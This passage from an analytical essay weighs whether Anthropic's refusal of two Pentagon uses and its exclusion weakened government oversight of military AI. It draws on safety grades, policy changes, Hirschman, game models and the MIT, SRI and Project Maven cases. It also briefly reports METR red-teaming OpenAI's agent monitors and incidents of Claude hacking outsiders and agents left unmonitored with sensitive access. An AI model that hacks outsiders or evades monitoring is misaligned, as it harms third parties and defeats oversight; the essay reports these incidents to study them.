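The objection to premise 2 is that a refusal may change what the state wants. Officials might postpone lethal autonomous warfare if a developer tells them its model is too unreliable for it, and a public dispute can make a programme politically harder to continue. But the Pentagon's demand for AI comes from a department-wide strategy, and it signed agreements with eight companies for classified work two months after excluding Anthropic. Those agreements are evidence that the department wants AI in general, but not that it wants the two uses Anthropic prohibited. If it never wants those uses, a replacement supplier without the prohibitions will do the same work Anthropic did. Records of which tasks the department cancelled, delayed or reassigned would help test the objection, especially if they included any new task that would have broken Anthropic's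 terms.

Premise 3 is false if the departing company is hard to replace. Anthropic's head start on classified networks was one reason to expect that replacing it would be hard. A buyer without a good substitute has to soften its terms or go without, and either way the refusal protects the limit. But a replacement only has to be good enough for the task, and three other frontier developers already held Pentagon awards. A mediocre replacement could also do more harm than a good one, because the department would be using a less dependable model for the same job. The best evidence would be comparative tests on the department's own tasks and a record of how long each office took to switch.

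Premise 4 assumes that fewer restrictions in a contract mean fewer limits on what the customer can do in practice. A supplier that agrees to all lawful uses may still limit its customer through technical controls, as OpenAI says it does. But the supplier might loosen those controls under pressure, because a customer whose lawful request is blocked can cite the contract and ask for the change. Outsiders could not tell from the contracts alone how often this happens. They would need a log of blocked requests and of what the supplier did after each complaint.

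The Pentagon's case is strongest against premise 5. Statutes, departmental directives, commanders, inspectors general, Congress and the courts already limit what the armed forces may do. Voters can influence some of these, but they did not elect Anthropic. A company can also abandon its limits at any time, as Anthropic did with most of them during the negotiations. On this view, the exclusion removed a private rule that should never have governed public decisions.

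Anthropic replies that the law has not kept up with AI surveillance, and Deeks's work suggests that the public checks are weak in practice. These are good reasons to improve the law, but they justify private limits mainly as a stopgap until someone does. Signs that the gap is being filled would include Congress passing equivalent prohibitions, the department tightening its directives, or inspectors getting access to records of how officials use the replacement models.

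Even if all five premises are true, they imply only that government AI would run under fewer limits. Concluding that oversight capacity would weaken requires a further step, because limits on use are only one part of that capacity, and a department that dictates terms to its suppliers has gained some control over them. Its capacity would weaken if the supplier's limits had provided a check that no public body provided, or if the supplier took away knowledge the state could not get elsewhere.

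That loss of knowledge could happen even if premises 4 and 5 were false. Amodei (2026) argues in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that whether people can misuse an AI system depends on the safeguards its developers build and how they test them. A replacement supplier might accept the same contractual limits as Anthropic and still know less about how its models fail, or share less of what it knows with the government.

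### Whether the excluded developer is more cautious

The *AI Safety Index* (2026) covers all four companies that won Pentagon awards in July 2025, which allows a direct comparison. It is published by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from technology. For the July 2026 edition, a panel of seven experts graded nine developers on 37 indicators in six areas, using US letter grades, where an A is worth 4.0 and an F is worth 0.

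| Developer | Grade, winter 2025 | Grade, summer 2026 | Score, summer 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | C+ | C+ | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | C+ | C | 2.28 |
| Google DeepMind | C | C | 2.01 |
| xAI | D | F | 0.65 |

Anthropic had the highest overall score and led in five of the six areas. OpenAI led in the sixth, risk assessment, because it ran a broader set of evaluations and worked with a wider range of outside testers. Excluding Anthropic lowers the average score of the four from 1.90 to 1.65, which is consistent with premise 1. But the gap between Anthropic and OpenAI is only 0.38, while the gap between Google DeepMind and xAI is 1.36. The effect of excluding Anthropic therefore depends heavily on which company takes over its Pentagon work. OpenAI's grade is only slightly lower than Anthropic's, whereas the institute found no evidence that xAI has a meaningful safety team.

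The grades are an imperfect test of premise 1. The panel used public documents and a company survey, which xAI did not return, so a company that publishes more gives the graders more to reward. Military use is also one of the indicators, and the panel collected evidence until 3 June 2026, when the Pentagon dispute was already well known. The military-use indicator probably did not create Anthropic's lead, since it belongs to only one of the six areas. The reviewers also criticised Anthropic for "questionable military engagements", including a reported link to a strike on a school in Minab, Iran, that killed around 120 children.

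Amodei's response to questions about that strike also shows how narrow Anthropic's limits were. According to the Future of Life Institute, he said he did not know how the military had used Claude, but the use did not cross the company's red lines because a human made the final decision. Anthropic could be the most cautious of the four companies and still have placed few limits on how the military uses AI in war.

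METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models and reviews developers' evidence about risk, has closer access to the companies than the index panel did, but its October 2026 reviews do not rank them. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) examines Anthropic's argument that its models were unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against their developers' intentions. The reviewers thought Anthropic was probably right, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited, and they did not think the report justified confidently ruling out the danger. They relied only on the internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed publication or removed passages, but it removed nothing.

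*Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (Rein and Kaufman, 2026) describes METR's three-week search for weaknesses in OpenAI's internal monitoring as it stood on 21 July. METR found several, but did not assess the changes OpenAI was then making. Investigators who can read a company's code and interview its engineers will usually find more faults than reviewers who read its report. METR may have found these weaknesses partly because of the access OpenAI allowed, so they are poor evidence that Anthropic's monitoring was better.

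METR learned more about Anthropic in November. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's own early-warning threshold. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic gave the organisation extensive access, then redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the redactions protected confidential information that could help other developers move faster. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk, but readers cannot check most of the reasons for them.

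Taking part in such exercises is some evidence of caution, but it does not set Anthropic apart from its closest rivals, since Google, Meta and OpenAI also took part in the pilot study for METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. xAI did not take part, which fits its low grade in the index. Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, gives a more basic reason why comparison is hard. Companies do not make standardised safety claims that outsiders can cleanly verify, and good scores on published tests may only mean that training taught the model to do well on those tests.

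Disclosure can also distort a comparison in the other direction. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, Mowshowitz reviews failures that Anthropic reported in August 2026, including a case of unmonitored AI agents with access to sensitive resources and a production training run that trained directly on misaligned behaviour. A company that had the same problems but didn't disclose them would look safer.

### Anthropic's changes to its own policy

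Anthropic also retreated from a safety commitment. Its Responsible Scaling Policy, a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, had committed the company to pause development and deployment if it could not put adequate safeguards in place. Version 3.0, released on 24 February 2026, the day Hegseth gave Amodei his deadline, dropped that commitment (Anthropic, 2026).

Williams and Freund compared the old and new policies in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic had committed to protecting future, more capable models from theft by hostile states, but the new policy made this a recommendation for the whole industry. Anthropic kept its existing safeguards and promised to publish a report on overall risk every three to six months. It also promised to make a serious effort to match any competitor's more effective safeguards if the cost was comparable. The old policy had been weaker than many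 readers thought, because a footnote allowed Anthropic to lower its safeguards if competitors did not have similar ones. Williams and Freund disliked the new version at first but came to see it more favourably, because they preferred openness about constraints to promises that a company would not keep. They still objected that Anthropic largely sets its own goals and judges its own progress.

Anthropic's main reason for the change was a version of the adverse-selection argument. If it slowed down while others did not, less responsible developers could take the lead, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor quotes an executive who thought it made no sense to "make unilateral commitments" while competitors raced ahead. Two days after giving up one limit to keep competing, Anthropic refused to give up two others to keep its work at the Pentagon. The decisions are consistent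 if Anthropic thought the Pentagon limits mattered more or that it would lose less by keeping them. But they suggest that its caution depends on the subject and on what it stands to lose, so a single safeguard score, as in the worked example, is too simple to describe the company.

Anthropic lists four further versions of the policy, the latest in effect since 8 July. The changes recorded in Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) include new thresholds for AI that automates research and for AI that could help create novel biological and chemical weapons. Frequent revision may mean that a company is learning, but it also makes it harder for a government to hold the company to any commitment. The Future of Life Institute found that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had also weakened or abandoned pledges to pause.

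Actions that require a sacrifice are better evidence than policies, because a careless company has less reason to imitate them. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reproduces and discusses an October exchange in which Amodei relied on such actions in replying to Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate. Amodei's examples included strict filtering of biological requests, a delay to the Mythos model, a refusal to sell to companies based in China, and the clash with the Pentagon. Calvin's case against Anthropic included the new scaling policy, heavy spending on faster AI research, and a draft federal bill that would have overridden much state law. He also cited a letter to Congress that blamed a misconfiguration for incidents in which Claude had hacked outsiders. Anthropic later walked back the letter.

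The letter is the most relevant of these to government oversight, because Congress relies partly on developers to explain such incidents. Amodei accepted that Anthropic could have handled the letter and the bill better. He chose the costly actions on the list himself, and ranking the three companies fairly would require similar lists for OpenAI and Google.

The most recent evidence is also mixed. Zinner's *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (2026) reports that Anthropic told investors on 10 November that it had met its policy's threshold for AI-assisted research doubling the pace of progress. The company based this on what it expected from future models, which is more cautious than waiting for proof from current ones. On 30 November it paused the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security measures could catch up (Eadicicco, *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced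 AI models to improve safety*, 2026). Such a pause probably costs sales. But earlier that month, *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, group says* (ABC News, 2026) reported that the company was developing its systems twice as quickly as the year before. OpenAI has made comparable sacrifices. Cotra notes that both companies reported slowing some of their training after safety incidents.

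This evidence supports ranking Anthropic well above xAI and probably slightly above OpenAI and Google, though another year's evidence could change where those two rank. Most of it concerns how the companies develop and release models for the public, and good practice there does not guarantee the same on a classified network. Anthropic's refusal of the two disputed military uses is direct evidence of caution, but one company's case cannot establish that developers who leave government work are generally more cautious than those who stay.

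## Whether refusing or staying gives a developer more influence

A careful developer that stops supplying the Pentagon also loses its chance to argue with the department as a supplier. The economist Albert Hirschman described this problem in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). When an organisation gets worse, its customers or members can either leave or stay and complain. Hirschman observed that the people who care most about quality are often the first to leave if they have somewhere better to go. They would also have pressed hardest for improvement, so the organisation loses its best critics as it declines.

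One of Hirschman's examples was Nigeria's state railway, which stayed inefficient even though lorries competed with it for freight. The railway could rely on public money, so losing customers did it little harm, and the customers who might have forced it to improve had switched to lorries.

The Pentagon is in a similar position if it can easily replace an AI supplier. It loses little when one company leaves, and it no longer has to answer that company's objections. But everyone agrees that late trains are bad, whereas the Pentagon and Anthropic disagreed about whether the two usage restrictions were good. A freight customer also knows when a delivery is late, but Anthropic could not see how the department used Claude, so it might not have known when to object.

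### The threat to leave

Hirschman argued that being able to leave easily makes people less willing to complain, but gives their complaints more force because the organisation knows they might go. He therefore did not conclude that critics should always stay. By the same reasoning, a supplier that will obviously never leave has little bargaining power.

Hirschman also warned about critics who stay too long. Some American officials who doubted the Vietnam War kept their posts because they believed they were preventing something worse, and this reason for staying grew stronger as the war went on. An AI company that hopes to be a moderating influence can keep staying for the same reason unless it decides beforehand what would make it leave, as Anthropic did with its two restrictions.

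In February 2026 Anthropic's threat to leave was unusually credible. The newsletter Understanding AI pointed out that the company could easily afford to lose a $200 million contract. Even if the Pentagon paid it all at once, the contract was worth only about 1 per cent of Anthropic's projected $18 billion revenue for the year. If Anthropic left, the Pentagon would also have to rebuild internal systems around another model.

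Hegseth's threat of a supply chain risk designation made refusal much more expensive, because Anthropic now risked losing several billion dollars of other business as well as the contract. Hirschman had noted that when an organisation can punish people for leaving, their complaints carry less weight, because it has less reason to fear that they will go. The designation was also a risk for the Pentagon. Understanding AI suggested that companies with mostly private customers might give up Pentagon work rather than stop using Claude. But in the early reactions described in the California case, business customers grew wary of Anthropic.

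A supplier's influence also depends on how many others can do the job. Gans, Goldfarb and Lederman (2017), in *Exit, Tweets and Loyalty*, built a formal model in which customers are more likely to complain in concentrated markets, and tested it on tweets to major US airlines. A firm with few rivals tends to earn more from each customer, so it has more reason to keep an unhappy one. Similar reasoning applies to a buyer with few suppliers, although defence contracts are very different from airline complaints. The Pentagon had most reason to listen to Anthropic when Claude was the only model on its classified networks, and it has less reason each time it adds another supplier.

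### "If I refuse, someone worse will do it"

If the Pentagon is going to use AI anyway, a careful developer may think it should be the one to supply the model. Philosophers have argued about this reasoning for decades, often using weapons research as the example.

In "A Critique of Utilitarianism" (1973), Bernard Williams imagined George, a newly qualified chemist with poor health, small children and no job. An older colleague can get George a post in a laboratory that researches chemical weapons. George opposes these weapons, but if he refuses, the job will go to someone without his scruples, who will probably pursue the research with more zeal.

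Utilitarians judge an action by its overall consequences, so they would tell George to take the job. Williams objected that this ignores the idea that each of us is specially responsible for what we do, rather than for what other people do. He connected this idea with integrity. On this view, Anthropic would be complicit in surveillance carried out with Claude in a way it would not be if the Pentagon used a rival's model, even if the same number of people were under surveillance.

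Jonathan Glover (1975), in *It makes no difference whether or not I do it*, gave more weight to consequences. He took from Aleksandr Solzhenitsyn's Nobel lecture the principle that even if lies come to dominate the world, they should not do so with my help. Glover objected that other people may suffer so that we can keep our own hands clean. He also denied that people lose their integrity whenever they override a moral feeling, because on reflection they may find that it conflicts with others they have.

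This objection matters for public oversight because people the state improperly monitors gain nothing from knowing that Anthropic did not supply the model. Integrity may justify the company's refusal, but that does not mean the refusal protected anyone.

Even so, Glover thought that the weapons scientist's excuse often fails even if only consequences matter, because it leaves out many of them. Another applicant who missed out on the job would probably just complain about the shortage of work, whereas a scientist who refuses it on principle may make the research less respectable among colleagues and can campaign against it without looking like a hypocrite. Refusing also leaves the scientist free to do something more useful.

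Glover considered a scientist who takes the job but plans to work as slowly as possible without getting fired. He worried that the constant deceit would spread to the rest of the scientist's life. The Pentagon similarly feared that Anthropic, as a supplier with moral objections, would stay and quietly make its product worse. A customer can deal with an open refusal more easily because it knows what it will not get.

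These side effects depend on who refuses. Glover wrote that someone like Bertrand Russell breaking with the majority could matter a great deal, but that most people attract far less interest. Williams thought George's choice would set no precedent, because he was not a public enough figure and other chemists had probably made up their minds. Anthropic's position is more like Russell's, because its dispute with the Pentagon was national news and its closest competitors were facing the same demand.

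A weaker version of the excuse is that one supplier's contribution is too small to matter. Glover answered it with a story about 100 bandits who each steal one villager's lunch of 100 beans. Feeling guilty, they switch to taking one bean each from every plate. No villager would notice one missing bean, but all the villagers still go hungry. Glover concluded that each bandit is responsible for a hundredth of the harm to each villager. By the same reasoning, if eight AI companies each handled a small part of a surveillance programme, each would share responsibility for any harm the programme caused.

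### The break-even chance of replacement

Suppose staying leads to expected harm of 10, a replacement supplier would cause harm of 14, and there is no harm if nobody takes over. If the chance of replacement is p, leaving leads to expected harm of 14p. Leaving therefore reduces expected harm only when p is below 10/14, or about 71 per cent. Expected harm from leaving is 7 if the chance of replacement is 50 per cent and 12.6 if it is 90 per cent.

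Whether leaving reduces expected harm depends on how likely the developer is to be replaced and how much worse the replacement would be. Suppose the developer would cause harm of 10 by staying. If a replacement would cause harm of 20, leaving helps only when the chance of replacement is below 50 per cent. If it would cause harm of 11, leaving helps up to a chance of about 91 per cent. Companies are not neutral judges of their rivals, and a developer that thinks its rivals are much worse will usually find a reason to stay.

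In Anthropic's case, the chance of replacement was close to 100 per cent, because xAI had agreed to supply its model for classified work before Hegseth's deadline. A delay could still have reduced the harm. If a replacement started seven months into a two-year contract, it would cause harm for only 17 of the 24 months, and the total harm would be about 9.9. But the government's six-month phase-out let the Pentagon keep using Claude while it brought in other suppliers, which made a long gap less likely.

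With replacement nearly certain, staying would do less harm on these numbers. But that calculation applies only if Anthropic could stay and keep its limits, which the Pentagon had ruled out, so the replacement should be compared with Anthropic working on the Pentagon's terms. If dropping the limits raised the harm from Anthropic's own work to 13, the break-even chance of replacement would rise to about 93 per cent. If the harm rose to 14, leaving could not make matters worse. Anthropic might even do more harm than a less scrupulous rival if Claude were better at the disputed tasks.

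The calculation also leaves out the effects of refusal on other people and on later negotiations. In the original example, leaving adds 4 units of harm if replacement is certain, so refusal reduces harm overall only if it prevents more than 4 units elsewhere. It might do so by signalling to legislators that a company with inside knowledge considers a use unsafe, or by encouraging others to refuse. Glover wrote that "acts of moral independence help to create a climate where social pressures are less". Such effects can build on themselves, as when people sell a falling currency because others are selling it, but Glover admitted that it is hard to know where such a spiral will start or how fast it will go.

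A refusal can set a precedent that strengthens or weakens developers' influence. If Anthropic had given in, the Pentagon would have learned that pressure works, and the company's next threat to leave would have been less believable. By refusing, Anthropic kept its credibility but gave the government a chance to show other suppliers what happens to a company that refuses.

Anthropic also kept some bargaining power because the government still wanted its models. TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026), a court filing by four technology trade associations, cites press reports that the Pentagon expanded its use of Anthropic's Mythos while fighting the company in court. A developer with a less capable model would probably have had less influence after being excluded.

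No reliable estimates exist for any of these effects. Williams warned that people often add implausible distant effects to a calculation to get the respectable answer. A company that wants to refuse can overestimate its influence on others as easily as one that wants to stay can exaggerate its rivals' faults.

Some people would also dispute that a less scrupulous supplier causes more harm. In *The Sniper and the Psychopath*, Duncan MacIntosh imagines a platoon whose members keep dying as they try to rescue a wounded comrade from a sniper. A psychopath in the platoon shoots the wounded man, which lets the others retreat. MacIntosh uses the story to argue that a weapons industry with doubtful motives can sometimes produce morally better results. If the Pentagon needed a disputed use of AI to prevent a greater harm, the replacement supplier might cause less harm by allowing it than the original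 developer would by refusing. But the psychopath in the story is right about what will save the platoon, whereas Anthropic objected to lethal autonomous warfare partly because it considered Claude too unreliable for the job.

### Why refusal works better jointly

The break-even calculation is difficult mostly because of the replacement supplier. If the other capable suppliers also refuse, the government has to accept the limit or do without the work. But each supplier has a reason to drop the limit while others hold it. This can be modelled as a simple game in which two suppliers each decide whether to hold a limit or accept the government's terms without it. The table gives the payoff to one of them.

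| This supplier's choice | The other supplier holds | The other supplier accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Hold the limit | 3 | 0 |
| Accept without it | 4 | 1 |

Each supplier gets a higher payoff by accepting, whatever the other does. Both therefore accept and get 1 each, although they would have got 3 each by holding. This is a prisoners' dilemma, in which individually sensible choices leave all the players worse off. The payoffs cover only the suppliers, and the government may prefer that both accept.

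Repeated contracts can make holding worthwhile. A supplier that accepts while the other holds gains 1 immediately, but if the other then accepts in every later round, the first supplier loses 2 each time. With no fixed last round, holding is worthwhile if suppliers value each round at least a third as much as the one before. Suppliers also need to know what terms the others have agreed to, which is difficult when contracts are secret.

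Employees can also change the payoffs. Suppose that accepting angers staff, and the resulting resignations and lost recruits lower the company's payoff by 1.5. Accepting then yields 2.5 if the other supplier holds and −0.5 if the other supplier accepts. The payoffs from holding are still 3 and 0, so holding is the better choice in both cases.

A government penalty can undo this. Suppose that a supplier that holds out alone also loses 5. Holding out is then worth 3 if the other supplier holds out and −5 if it accepts, so each supplier does best by doing what it expects the other to do. Holding out makes sense only if a supplier is at least 90 per cent sure that the other will too. Doubt about the other supplier is therefore enough to break joint refusal, even if both still find it attractive.

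Martin's *Spillovers from Voice and Exit* describes a similar difference between complaining and leaving. One party's complaints become less effective as another's become more effective, whereas the option to leave is more valuable when others have it too. Eight suppliers inside the Pentagon may compete for its attention, but each can make a stronger threat to leave if the other seven might follow.

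Antitrust law limits how far competitors can coordinate. In *FTC v. Superior Court Trial Lawyers Association* (1990), the US Supreme Court ruled against lawyers who had jointly refused court-appointed cases until the District of Columbia paid them more. A court might treat an agreement about surveillance differently because it is not a demand for money. Companies would still face less legal risk by making separate public commitments than by agreeing terms in private.

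### Whether Anthropic's rivals held

*Big Tech's Moment of Truth on AI Safety*, a February 2026 article in Just Security, urged OpenAI, Google and xAI to join Anthropic in rejecting the Pentagon's demand. It argued that the makers of frontier models had bargaining power because there were so few such models, but only if the companies acted together. It also warned that a company that dropped its limits for a powerful customer would lose credibility on safety and might share the blame for later abuses, as Facebook did for violence in Myanmar.

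Developers had already failed to refuse jointly by the time Just Security updated the article on 25 February. That week, xAI had reportedly agreed to let the Pentagon use its model Grok in classified settings without restrictions. Two days before Anthropic's deadline, the Pentagon could therefore threaten to exclude the company knowing it had at least one replacement.

Employees at the other two companies gave Anthropic more support than their employers did. They signed an open letter, and some also backed Anthropic in a court brief. This was voice in Hirschman's sense, and in the game it would make accepting less attractive. It did not stop OpenAI from signing an "all lawful purposes" contract.

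OpenAI may have believed that it could enforce limits better from inside, through its technical controls, but its decision to accept the Pentagon's terms still weakened Anthropic's position. Glover used the example of people pushing a car uphill, where anyone who stops pushing makes the work harder for the rest. Similarly, each supplier that accepts the Pentagon's terms, whatever its reasons, makes it harder for the others to refuse.

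### What the designation does to other suppliers

Because of the designation, a company that already depends on defence contracts may decide never to refuse the Pentagon's terms, while one with little government business may decide not to bid at all.

The four trade associations, including TechNet, emphasised the second risk. They told the D.C. Circuit in April that technology companies would "rationally recalculate" whether government work was worth the business risk. Their members had expected contract disputes to be handled as such, under known rules and with a chance to respond. They also feared that agencies could use the threat of a designation to challenge other ordinary commercial terms.

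The associations described problems for companies that had no dispute with the Pentagon. A contractor had to ask, "is Claude touching, in any way, anything we do to perform this contract?" That question is hard to answer when Claude has helped write code throughout a company's products and nobody has recorded which lines it wrote. Some members found no workable substitute for Claude on certain tasks, and in some cases replacing it while keeping the same level of security would take at least six months. Contractors also said they had to begin complying within days or weeks, long before the Pentagon's 180-day deadline. A company that builds on another developer's model now has to consider whether that developer might fall out with the government.

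The associations represent companies that want favourable contract terms, and they predicted withdrawals but did not document any. The Pentagon's agreements with eight companies the next month suggest that the designation did not deter large suppliers from classified work. If a smaller company quietly decided not to bid, that would be much harder to detect.

The risk of designation is greatest for companies with limits they intend to keep. Suppose a contract is worth 6 to a company and a designation would cost it 50. A company with firm limits might see a 20 per cent chance of a dispute ending in designation. Its expected loss of 10 exceeds the value of the contract, so it does not bid. A company willing to accept any term has almost no such risk. The risk of designation could therefore cause adverse selection before negotiations begin, and the Pentagon might never learn which careful suppliers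 it had lost.

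## What followed earlier refusals of defence and police work

Earlier refusals give some evidence of how likely another supplier is to take over and how much worse it would be. The useful facts about each refusal are who left and why, who took over, what limits the new supplier worked under, and what the state lost or learned. Claims about who took over need the most checking, because news reports often name the best-known company in the field.

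### Two universities give up military research

In 1969 the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) owned the Instrumentation Laboratory, which designed guidance systems for the Apollo spacecraft and for the Navy's nuclear missiles. Students and academics protested against its work on Poseidon, a submarine-launched missile that could carry several warheads. MIT's executive committee then decided that the university should not take on new work on weapons meant for operational use. MIT's president, Howard Johnson, gave the laboratory a year to show that it could serve its sponsors under this rule, and concluded in May 1970 that it could not. The laboratory, by then named after its founder, Charles Stark Draper, became an independent nonprofit company in July 1973.

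The same engineers carried on with the work, so the Navy did not need a replacement. *Draper at 25* (Morgan, O'Connor and Hoag, 2019), the laboratory's own history, reports that every government contract moved from MIT to the new company. In 1971, while MIT still owned the laboratory, the Navy put it in charge of the guidance system for the next missile, Trident I, which went into service in 1979. A company has reason to dwell on its successes in its own history, but the American Institute of Physics (AIP) also records that MIT gave up this laboratory and kept its other big defence laboratory, Lincoln.

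When the Draper laboratory became independent, MIT lost its power to refuse the laboratory's projects. During the trial year, a committee under the chemist John Sheehan had reviewed research proposals from both laboratories, and doubts about whether Trident I met the new rule had delayed Draper's proposal. Morgan and colleagues list easier decision-making, without the "Institute hierarchy", as a benefit of independence. The government kept access to the laboratory's expertise, and the laboratory kept its supply of recruits from MIT, where 725 graduate students completed degrees as Draper Fellows over the next 25 years.

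Stanford University had a similar dispute over the Stanford Research Institute (SRI), a contract research organisation it had founded in 1946. Leslie (1993), in *The Cold War and American Science*, reports that SRI held $28.7 million in military contracts in 1969, compared with $16.4 million for the university itself. SRI's projects included chemical weapons research and studies of counterinsurgency surveillance in Thailand. Most members of a committee of staff and students wanted Stanford to sell SRI with covenants forbidding such "morally offensive" research. SRI's employees had little sympathy for restrictions, and in May 1969 the trustees decided to divest SRI without imposing any.

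The sale terms gave Stanford 1 per cent of SRI's gross operating revenue, up to a total of $25 million. At SRI's 1969 revenue of $58 million, that came to $580,000 a year, so the university would keep earning money from research it no longer wanted to own. SRI had no endowment and depended on client contracts (Cook, 1980, *Planning for research freedom at SRI*), so it had little room to turn work away. It is unclear whether SRI took on more of the disputed research after independence.

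Stanford also banned classified research on campus, with a more measurable effect. The ban covered about $2 million of contracts at its electronics laboratories. When one of those laboratories closed, 25 of its staff went to SRI and took $800,000 in contracts with them, and six others started businesses. It is uncertain where the remaining $1.2 million went.

Many of the student activists at MIT wanted the university to keep its laboratories and stop or redirect the weapons work, and a radical minority on Stanford's committee argued for the same thing. In Hirschman's terms, they preferred voice to exit. They were right on the narrow question of influence, because both universities lost their ability to restrict the research when they ended their own involvement.

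### Who took over Project Maven

In April 2017 the Pentagon started Project Maven, which aimed to use AI to find people, vehicles and buildings in drone footage. Google signed an 18-month contract for it that September. After the contract became public in March 2018, several employees resigned and more than 4,000 signed a letter demanding that Google cancel it. On 1 June Diane Greene, the head of Google's cloud business, told staff that the contract would lapse in March 2019 and that there would be "no follow-on to Maven", according to Fortune (2018). Google had told employees that the deal was worth only $9 million, but leaked messages showed that executives saw potential for $250 million a year.

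Google's departure was less complete than Greene had suggested. The Intercept (2019) obtained an email in which Kent Walker, Google's head of global affairs, told staff that another technology company would take over the work and run some of it on Google's ordinary cloud servers. Google's internal ethics review had approved the arrangement. Walker did not name the company or explain how Google would be paid.

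Later reports disagree about which companies replaced Google on Project Maven. The Next Web's *Palantir took over Project Maven* (2019) names Palantir, which later became Claude's integrator. Windows Central's *When Google abandoned a Pentagon project in 2018* names Microsoft and Amazon. The most detailed account, Kraus's *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare* (2026), a review of the journalist Katrina Manson's book on Maven, also names Microsoft and Amazon, but its details suggest a more complicated handover.

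According to Kraus, the Maven team kept using Google's algorithms after the contract ended, and another company maintained them until Apple bought it in early 2020 and stopped the work. Kraus does not name the company, but it was probably Xnor.ai, a small AI company. The Washington Times (2020) reported that Apple had just acquired Xnor.ai and immediately cancelled its work on Maven.

Palantir worked on a different part of Maven, the platform that displays its data and detections to users, and began in 2018 while Google was still under contract. Poulson's *Pentagon certified Palantir as only supplier for artificial intelligence targeting tool* describes the company's $91.2 million Maven contract, which started in September 2020, nine months after The Next Web's article. The Maven team had also enlisted Microsoft alongside Google at the outset. Google's exit probably left more work for all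 of these companies, but the maintenance firm is the only one known to have taken over Google's own algorithms.

No public source describes any usage restrictions that these companies attached to their work. Outsiders have also found it harder to learn about Maven since the protests. Its budget is classified, and the programme became exempt from journalists' freedom of information requests soon after the 2018 controversy. The timing suggests a connection but does not prove one.

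Some people in the programme think Google's refusal led to deaths. In August 2021 a US drone strike in Kabul killed ten civilians, and a Maven team member wrote that they would have survived if Google's resistance had not delayed the use of AI on drone cameras. This is hard to establish, because the military had Google's algorithms throughout the contract and for some months afterwards, and Apple's purchase, not Google's refusal, ended their upkeep. Maven's early detections were also wrong more than half the time. The refusal may still have slowed improvement by taking Google's engineers off the project, but nobody has published an estimate of the delay.

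### Whether the refusal produced the Pentagon's ethics principles

In February 2020 the Pentagon adopted five principles for its use of AI, and there is good evidence that Google's refusal contributed to this. Klare (2019), in *Pentagon Board Issues AI Guidelines*, reports that the defence secretary, Jim Mattis, asked for recommendations in 2018 after the revolt at Google, because the department needed Silicon Valley's expertise and feared more resistance. The request went to the Defense Innovation Board, an advisory body chaired by Eric Schmidt, the former executive chairman of Google's parent company. The board published its proposals on 31 October 2019 after a 15-month study, so it must have started in about July 2018, within weeks of Greene's announcement.

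Pentagon officials made the same link. AFP's *Pentagon adopts 'ethical principles' for artificial intelligence use* (2020) quotes Lieutenant General Jack Shanahan, who had overseen Maven, as saying that with such principles and more openness three years earlier, "maybe we would have had a different outcome". He told PBS that the principles were helping to win back the technology industry's support.

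The Defense Innovation Board's *AI Principles* gives other reasons for the study: AI is brittle, its norms are unsettled, China and Russia are investing in it, and the department's own AI strategy had promised guiding principles. Some version of the principles might therefore have appeared without Google's refusal, which most likely affected when the Pentagon acted and how much it cared about persuading engineers.

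The principles address the department's ability to oversee AI. According to the U.S. Department of Defense's *DOD Adopts Ethical Principles for Artificial Intelligence*, staff must understand how a system was built, its methods must be auditable, its uses must be well defined and tested throughout its life, and the department must be able to switch it off if it behaves in unintended ways. But the principles don't prohibit any use of AI, and the department decides what counts as "appropriate levels of judgment and care". Lucy Suchman, an anthropologist who studies military AI, worried that they were partly "an ethics-washing project". Shanahan defended the broad wording, arguing that specific rules would quickly become outdated and constrain soldiers.

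In FedScoop's *Google’s departure from Project Maven*, Shanahan says that the department had not explained the project openly and so lost control of how people saw it. He was glad to learn this before a war or crisis, when a supplier's sudden departure would have done more damage.

### Google's return to classified work

Days after announcing that it would not renew the Maven contract, Google published AI principles in which it promised not to build AI for weapons or for surveillance that violated internationally accepted norms. CBS News' *Google Pledges Not to Use AI for Weapons or Surveillance* reports that the company would still work with the military on non-combat tasks, and that its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, did not say how anyone would enforce the principles.

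Google cited its AI principles in October 2018 when it withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud contract worth up to $10 billion (Detrick 2018, *Google Passes on a $10 Billion Pentagon Cloud Contract*). It also withdrew because it lacked government certification for parts of the work. Microsoft won the contract, but the Pentagon cancelled it in 2021 after a long legal fight with Amazon. In December 2022, while its pledge not to build AI for weapons was still in force, Google was one of four companies that won places on the successor contract. Walker had already said in 2019 that the Maven decision was about "a discrete contract", not about working with the military in general.

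Google dropped the pledge in February 2025. According to Fortune (2025), Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a senior vice president, wrote that democracies should lead in AI and that like-minded companies and governments should work together to support national security. In April 2026 Google agreed to supply its Gemini models for classified networks, for any lawful purpose.

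About 1,000 employees signed a letter against the 2026 deal, but this time Google did not give way. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, reports several explanations from current and former staff. Layoffs had weakened employees' bargaining position, and after Maven the company had closed many of the internal mailing lists they had used to organise. Google could also point out that OpenAI, xAI, Microsoft and Amazon had accepted similar terms, and that Anthropic's designation showed the possible consequences of refusing.

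Google's pledge lasted less than seven years. Its removal complicates the idea that markets sort careful suppliers from careless ones, since Google counted as a careful supplier in 2018 and then helped to replace another careful supplier in 2026.

### Microsoft keeps its Army headset contract

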